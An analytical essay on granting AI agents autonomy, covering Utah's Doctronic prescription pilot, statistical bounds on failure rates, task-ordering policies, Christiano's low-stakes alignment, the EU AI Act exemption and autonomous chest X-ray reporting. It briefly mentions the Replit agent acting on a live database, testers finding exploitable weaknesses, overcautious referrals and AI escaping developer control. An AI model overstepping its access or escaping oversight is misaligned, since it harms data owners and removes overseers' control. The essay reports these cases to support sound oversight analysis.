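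Renewing a prescription is a routine task, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the severity of mistakes. The system can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Each renewal covers at most 90 days, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor. According to the agreement, outside testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit about three months into the pilot, but hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation. Still, the approved list of about 190 medicines includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding well within 90 days.

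#### How many renewals doctors review

The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

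Fortune (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) instead apply the first threshold, 250 renewals, to each category of medicine. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicine. If those are the categories, doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals before the system worked alone in all of them.

If none of 250 renewals is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful renewals is 1.2%. At that rate, the next 1,000 renewals would include 12 harmful ones. A company following the doubling rule would add only 250 renewals. After 1,250 clean renewals, the bound is 0.24%, which would mean 24 harmful renewals in the next 10,000. Counting 250 renewals in each category lowers the pooled bound to about 0.13%, but the bound for blood thinners alone would still be 1.2%.

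Reviewing the 1,000 afterwards limits the harm, because a doctor who spots a mistake can phone the patient before most of the supply is used. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 would give an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were reviewed and no mistakes were found.

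#### Results so far

Seven months into Utah's AI prescribing pilot, doctors were still checking every prescription renewal before it went out. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Overall, at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

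Nonalgorithmic also cites newer figures, covering January to September, from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the AI on these. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, more than 2% of completed renewals were flagged, which roughly fits the company's 97% figure.

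The record therefore includes objections, though an objection is much less serious than an injury. In the early months, Doctronic rated the disagreements as carrying from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, and it reports no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals had all been harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 1 in 200. The evidence about the AI acting alone is weaker still, because doctors were there to stop its bad renewals. At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, it would take more than 37 years to show that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000.

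The doctors may also have missed things because they judged the cases on information that the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. The AI asks whether patients have had their blood tests, and it refers some cases for new tests, but a patient's wrong answer may mislead both the AI and the reviewer. Utah has since brought in ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures.

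#### What a pass mark would show

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no passing score. Utah's later agreement with Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines, requires doctors to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

To pass the first stage, a system can have at most four disagreements in 250. A system that doctors would disagree with 2% of the time has a 44% chance of passing, and four disagreements are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Passing the second stage with nine disagreements in 1,000 lowers that upper limit to 1.6%. Doctronic's 97% agreement rate would fail both stages. Human doctors might fail too, since State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, notes that Doctronic's reviewers agree with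 the AI about as often as with each other. That is reassuring about the AI's ordinary judgement, but a high agreement rate is weak evidence about the worst mistakes, because a disagreement over a missing blood test counts the same as one over a dangerous drug interaction.

In April, the licensing board asked for the pilot to stop immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, which was a good answer for the first phase. In the third phase, however, reviewers would read only 5% to 10% of renewals, so on average 10 to 20 bad renewals would go out for each one a reviewer saw.

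Doctronic also hopes to expand what the system does. Reviewers judged 31% of its referrals to doctors overcautious, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. The extra approvals would be cases the AI used to refer, so its record on the renewals it already recommended is poor evidence about them. The founders also want to add injectable medicines and, according to Fortune, new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, for low-risk conditions. With a new antibiotic prescription, the AI would not be renewing a doctor's earlier decision, and the count of clean trials would start from zero.

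## Choosing which tasks are given autonomy first

Utah began its pilot with renewals and left new prescriptions for later. A company with several possible uses for an agent faces the same kind of choice. It could start with the easiest tasks, those where one failure does the least damage, those where the possible harm is smallest relative to the benefit, or those where it can learn the most from failures for the least money.

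Engineers have usually been advised to weigh several criteria together. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens first ask how automating a function would affect the people who work with it, including their workload and alertness. They then ask how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They also divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each part can have its own level of automation. An agent could therefore pick out old records for deletion while a person still deletes them.

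### Four tasks to put in order

Suppose a company is considering an agent for four tasks. One is refactoring, or tidying code without changing what it does. The success rates for queries and renewals are close to those reported for Fin and Doctronic, and the other figures are invented.

| Task | Runs done correctly | Cost of one severe failure | Saving per run | Runs before anyone notices a severe failure |
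|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring code | 70% | $10,000 (a live service breaks) | $100 | 100 |
| Answering customer queries | 76% | $500 (a wrong promise the company must honour) | $3 | 5,000 |
| Renewing prescriptions | 97% | $500,000 (a patient is seriously harmed) | $20 | 1,000 |
| Deleting old records | 99.99% | $100,000 (a needed file is gone for good) | $1 | 100,000 |

Most wrong runs have harmless results, such as code that fails its tests or a query that the agent passes to a person. The agent has done each of the four tasks 3,000 times under supervision without a severe failure, so the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 1 in 1,000 for each task.

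### Easiest first

A company that starts with the easiest task gives the agent deletion, then renewals, queries and refactoring.

The best argument for giving autonomy first to easy tasks with severe failures is that it frees reviewers for work that needs them more often. A reviewer of deletions costs as much per hour as any other, but encounters only one error in 10,000 records and will probably miss it out of boredom. The company loses little by moving that person to refactoring, where three runs in ten need attention. A short trial can also measure a success rate well.

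Even that measurement can be wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

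For deletion, though, the order would be bad even if the success rate were accurate. At the upper bound, the company risks $100 per record to save $1.

### Least severe first

Ordering the tasks by the harm one failure can do puts queries first, then refactoring, deletion and renewals. For this, the company needs to know only the most harm one failure can do, not how often failures happen. It can often work this out from the agent's permissions.

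Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) gives a reason to start with tasks where failures are mild. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. In such situations, developers can train a system on the decisions that come up in practice, without anticipating the tricky ones. If conditions change, the system does badly for a while, and retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

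Christiano was choosing a research problem rather than an order of deployment, and his definition of low-stakes covers more than severity. It requires the period over which average behaviour matters to be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain. A $500 mistake that nobody notices for five years is therefore not low-stakes. Christiano also warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Knight Capital's situation deteriorated this way in 45 minutes through small, valid orders.

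Narayanan and Kapoor think society already adopts AI in roughly this order. They earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical models that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because nobody can anticipate every condition in which a complex model must work. Driverless cars took more than two decades for a similar reason. Developers could expand each round of real driving only a little beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow wherever the consequences are serious.

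Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is good for fields where a regulator or hospital committee has to approve a new tool. It is weaker for office agents, which usually get their permissions from whoever sets up the software. Nobody had to approve the Replit agent's access to Jason Lemkin's live database. Deleting records doesn't look like safety-critical work, so the constraints on adoption they describe may not apply there.

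Another drawback of ranking tasks by severity alone is that it leaves out what the company gains. A worthless task whose failures cost $400 each would come before a very valuable one whose failures cost $500 each.

### Least possible harm for the benefit

The company can instead divide the upper bound on expected harm per run by the saving per run. The number of runs cancels out because harm and savings both grow in proportion to it. For refactoring, the bound is $10 (1/1,000 of $10,000) and the saving is $100, so the ratio is 0.1. The ratio is 0.17 for queries, 25 for renewals and 100 for deletion. Ranking the tasks from lowest ratio to highest exactly reverses the easiest-first order.

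A ratio below 1 means the task's benefits outweigh its expected losses even at the highest failure rate consistent with the trial results. By this measure, the agent could start on refactoring and queries now. Renewals would first need 75,000 runs without a failure, and deletion would need 300,000.

Like any comparison of upper bounds, this one favours the task that has been tested most. If the company had tested refactoring only 300 times, the ratio would have been 1, and queries would have come first. A high ratio is therefore a reason to test more or to limit the damage.

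### Cheapest lessons first

The remaining approach is to learn from early deployment. A failure in a task where mistakes do little harm may reveal a fault that would cause serious harm elsewhere, provided somebody notices it.

Suppose severe failures happen at a rate p and people notice one only k runs later. Another kp failures will happen in the meantime, on average, so if each failure costs S, the cost of learning about the fault is

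S × (1 + kp)

When p is 1 in 1,000, a lesson costs $3,000 from queries, $11,000 from refactoring, $1 million from renewals and $10 million from deletion. Lessons from deletion are the most expensive, even though a single failed deletion costs much less than a failed renewal, because about a hundred more files are lost before anyone notices that the first is missing.

Christiano has a formal version of this idea. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, k the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want, to grow no faster than

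ρk√T

The average loss per decision then falls as 1/√T, so making four times as many decisions halves it. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For deletion, a task that saves $1 a run, ρk is $100,000 times 100,000 runs, or $10 billion. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form when the training problem is convex (bowl-shaped). Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano relies on informal arguments that neural networks will behave similarly.

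Experience is more useful when it carries over to other work. Experience with driverless cars carries over quite well between cities. Jang's insurance model gives a city's own crash record only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its risk and takes the rest from the cities' pooled experience. But the task in every city is driving, whereas answering queries and deleting data are different tasks. The company would learn almost nothing about deletion from a million answered queries if the agent never used a delete command in any of them. To learn about deletion without risking permanent losses, the company needs deletions that it can reverse.

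### What a loss cap or an undo step changes

An obvious way to make deletions reversible is to hold deleted records in a recycle bin for 90 days. If people take six months on average to miss a file, and the chance of noticing is the same each month, nobody will have missed 61% of wrongly deleted files by the time the bin is emptied. The average cost of a failure falls only from $100,000 to about $61,000. Old records are easy to delete because nobody looks at them, and for the same reason people are slow to notice mistakes. If the company holds the files for three years, the share not missed in time falls to 0.25%, and the average failure costs about $300, including $50 to restore a file. Where privacy law requires prompt deletion, the company can't hold files that long.

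Suppose the company leaves blood thinners and other medicines that could do serious harm within one supply out of the renewals task. This lowers the cost of the worst failure to $5,000.

| How the company orders the tasks | Without limits | With limits on renewals and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | deletion, renewals, queries, refactoring | the same |
| Least severe first | queries, refactoring, deletion, renewals | deletion, queries, renewals, refactoring |
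| Least possible harm for the benefit | refactoring, queries, renewals, deletion | the same, but every ratio is now 0.3 or less |
| Cheapest lessons first | queries, refactoring, renewals, deletion | queries, renewals, refactoring, deletion |

With a three-year bin, deletion is now both the easiest task and the one whose failures are least severe. Starting with it is reasonable, though it was the worst choice when lost files could not be recovered. Deletion still ranks last by the ratio of harm to benefit, but the order matters less because 3,000 runs without a failure are now enough to justify autonomy on all four tasks. Deletion is still an expensive way to learn, at about $30,000 a lesson, because the bin reduces the cost of each mistake but doesn't help anyone notice it sooner.

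Giving autonomy to the easiest tasks first is therefore a sound policy when losses from failure are already small or reversible. Otherwise, the ratio of possible harm to benefit is the best of the four guides, because it is the only one that includes both severity and the company's gain.

### What waiting costs

Kalra and Groves (2017) argued in *The Enemy of Good* that delaying driverless cars can lead to more deaths. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

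RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of RAND's 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars are already nearly perfect when they go on sale in 2040. People adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

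The result depends on cars becoming safer sooner when more of them are on the road. Waymo's history suggests that mass use was less necessary for improving safety than this assumes. By Jang's account, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, which is less than Americans drive in two minutes. If injuries are a fair guide to deaths, requiring a large improvement before mass use would therefore have delayed Waymo by much less than the 20 years in RAND's example.

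Kalra also acknowledged that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry and cause the most deaths of all. Something similar happened to Cruise, which closed about fourteen months after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although Waymo kept growing. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company and had worked on Google's cars, and says this did not influence the research.

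A bigger difficulty is knowing when cars are 10% safer. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths at 80% power would take 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock. A hundred test cars would need over 2,000 years to drive that far.

This helps the case for starting early. Fifty-one billion miles is only about 1.6% of a year's driving in the United States. Human drivers would cause about 556 deaths over that distance. Cars that were 10% safer would cause 500, and if regulators had misjudged them and they were 10% worse, they would cause 612. The mistake would cause 56 more deaths than human drivers and would begin to show in the data, while RAND's two scenarios differ by 520,000 deaths. Even someone who thinks the model overstates the deaths from delay a hundredfold should probably accept that trade, as long as a bad car causes crashes one at a time and not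 across the whole fleet at once.

### Harms that people don't already cause

Kalra and Groves's argument works because people were already dying on the roads. More than 37,000 Americans died in crashes in 2016, so every year of delay had a price in the same kind of harm that the cars might do. To see what happens without such a price, let b be the saving per run, S the cost of a severe failure, p the agent's failure rate and h the rate at which people cause the same failure. Handing over the task is worthwhile if

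pS < b + hS

After n clean runs p is at most 3/n, so the company can be confident that this holds once

n > 3S / (b + hS)

If the saving is given no value, the agent only has to match people at avoiding the harm, however severe it is, so S cancels and n is 3/h. For road deaths, that gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles.

If people never cause the harm, h is zero and n is 3S/b, so the evidence needed grows in proportion to severity. Suppose the payment agent saves $1 a payment and no clerk would ever make its $50 million batch error. The company would then need 150 million clean payments, or 15 years of business. During those years it would lose the savings but have no batch errors.

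Most tasks lie in between. If doctors make the same dangerous mistake once in 10,000 renewals, the number of clean renewals needed falls from 75,000 to about 21,000. Counting the harm to patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment would lower the number further. The argument against waiting therefore applies partly to renewals, but hardly at all to deletion, where delay mostly means using more disk space.

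Navaie similarly proposes that claims in AI safety research should require more stringent evidence as the possible failures become more severe and less reversible, but declines to attach a number to this principle. That is right for a failure such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, where nobody can give a value for S. A company could still use the formula for a harm whose maximum cost it knows.

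### The European exemption for narrow procedural tasks

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is on a list, which includes selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets any one of four conditions. The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises these as performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of completed human work, detecting patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, and preparing for an assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

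None of this binds anyone yet. The amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, is in force, and the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) now gives 2 December 2027, rather than August 2026, as the date when the rules for listed uses will apply. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October only one had appeared. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the exemption but are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

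Freshfields, another law firm, lists two examples of narrow procedural tasks, which are turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into predefined classes. These tasks are easy, but the exemption depends more on how far the system influences a decision about someone than on how easy the task is, so it differs from a rule of giving autonomy to the easiest tasks first. Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption is unavailable where a system is part of a larger one, including an agentic one, whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This limit is sensible because an agent can do serious harm through a series of steps that each look procedural.

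A provider also can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, though it may help to show that a task is preparatory. A provider that markets a general-purpose agent for almost anything can't avoid the category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, either.

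The exemption does not account for exposure. A system that files the documents in a million benefit applications a year could plausibly count as narrow and procedural, yet if it misclassified one in 1,000, 1,000 people might wait for money they need. The category also covers only harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Refactoring code and deleting a company's old records are not on the list, so neither needs an exemption.

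Legislators had a good reason to classify systems by intended purpose. A provider can write down a purpose before release, and an inspector can compare it with the advertising, but nobody has a failure rate for rare harms at that stage. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a provider that uses the exemption must still document its assessment and register in a public database. The European Commission can also change the conditions later, so it could act on evidence from these systems once they have been in use.

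### Chest X-rays with nothing wrong

Most chest X-rays taken in primary care are normal, and confirming this takes radiologists a lot of time. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. It clears only images it rates as very likely to be normal and sends the rest to a person. Autonomy therefore starts with the easiest cases, but a cancer missed in one of them could go untreated.

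In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested the AI tool ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Expert readers found 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, 617 of them critically so. ChestLink would have cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal, nine had lesser abnormalities and one was critically abnormal.

One miss among 617 critical X-rays puts the upper bound on the tool's miss rate at 0.77%, or 1 in 130. The hospitals' own radiologists had missed 39 of 597, or 6.5%. The study is therefore easily large enough to show that the tool missed critical findings less often than the radiologists did, which is the comparison that matters when people already cause the harm. The tool achieved this by clearing few X-rays, and only 28% of the normal ones would have skipped the radiologist.

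The upper bound is higher when misses are counted as a share of cleared X-rays, since one miss in 130 is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6%. That figure reflects how ill the patients were. In a clinic where 2% of X-rays are critical, 100,000 X-rays would include 2,000 critical ones. The tool would miss about three of these at the measured rate and 15 at the upper bound, while radiologists would miss about 130 at the Danish rate.

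Oxipit has reported no clinically relevant errors in pilots covering more than 500,000 X-rays. If the tool cleared a fifth of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the error rate of 3 in 100,000 cleared X-rays, but only if somebody reread every cleared X-ray as carefully as the Danish experts did. Healthier patients could explain much of the difference between the pilots' record and the Danish one, and so could missed cancers that nobody has yet traced back to an X-ray.

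In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues also compared the kinds of mistake that software and radiologists make. They adjusted a commercial AI tool until it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had, 158 of 1,231. Of the tool's misses, 27 were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. The counts are small, but they suggest that a hospital requiring only an equal miss rate could have nearly doubled the number of critical misses.

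When the researchers made the tool's setting stricter, so that it caught at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, its critical misses became no more common than the radiologists'. At 98% it could still have cleared 53% of the normal X-rays, and at 99.9% it could have cleared 25%. The researchers chose the settings and measured these results on the same X-rays, so results on new ones will probably be somewhat worse. To show that a setting misses at most 1 in 1,000 critical X-rays, a hospital would have to test it on 3,000 critical X-rays without a miss. In the clinic where 2% of X-rays are critical, experts would have to read 150,000 X-rays to find that many.
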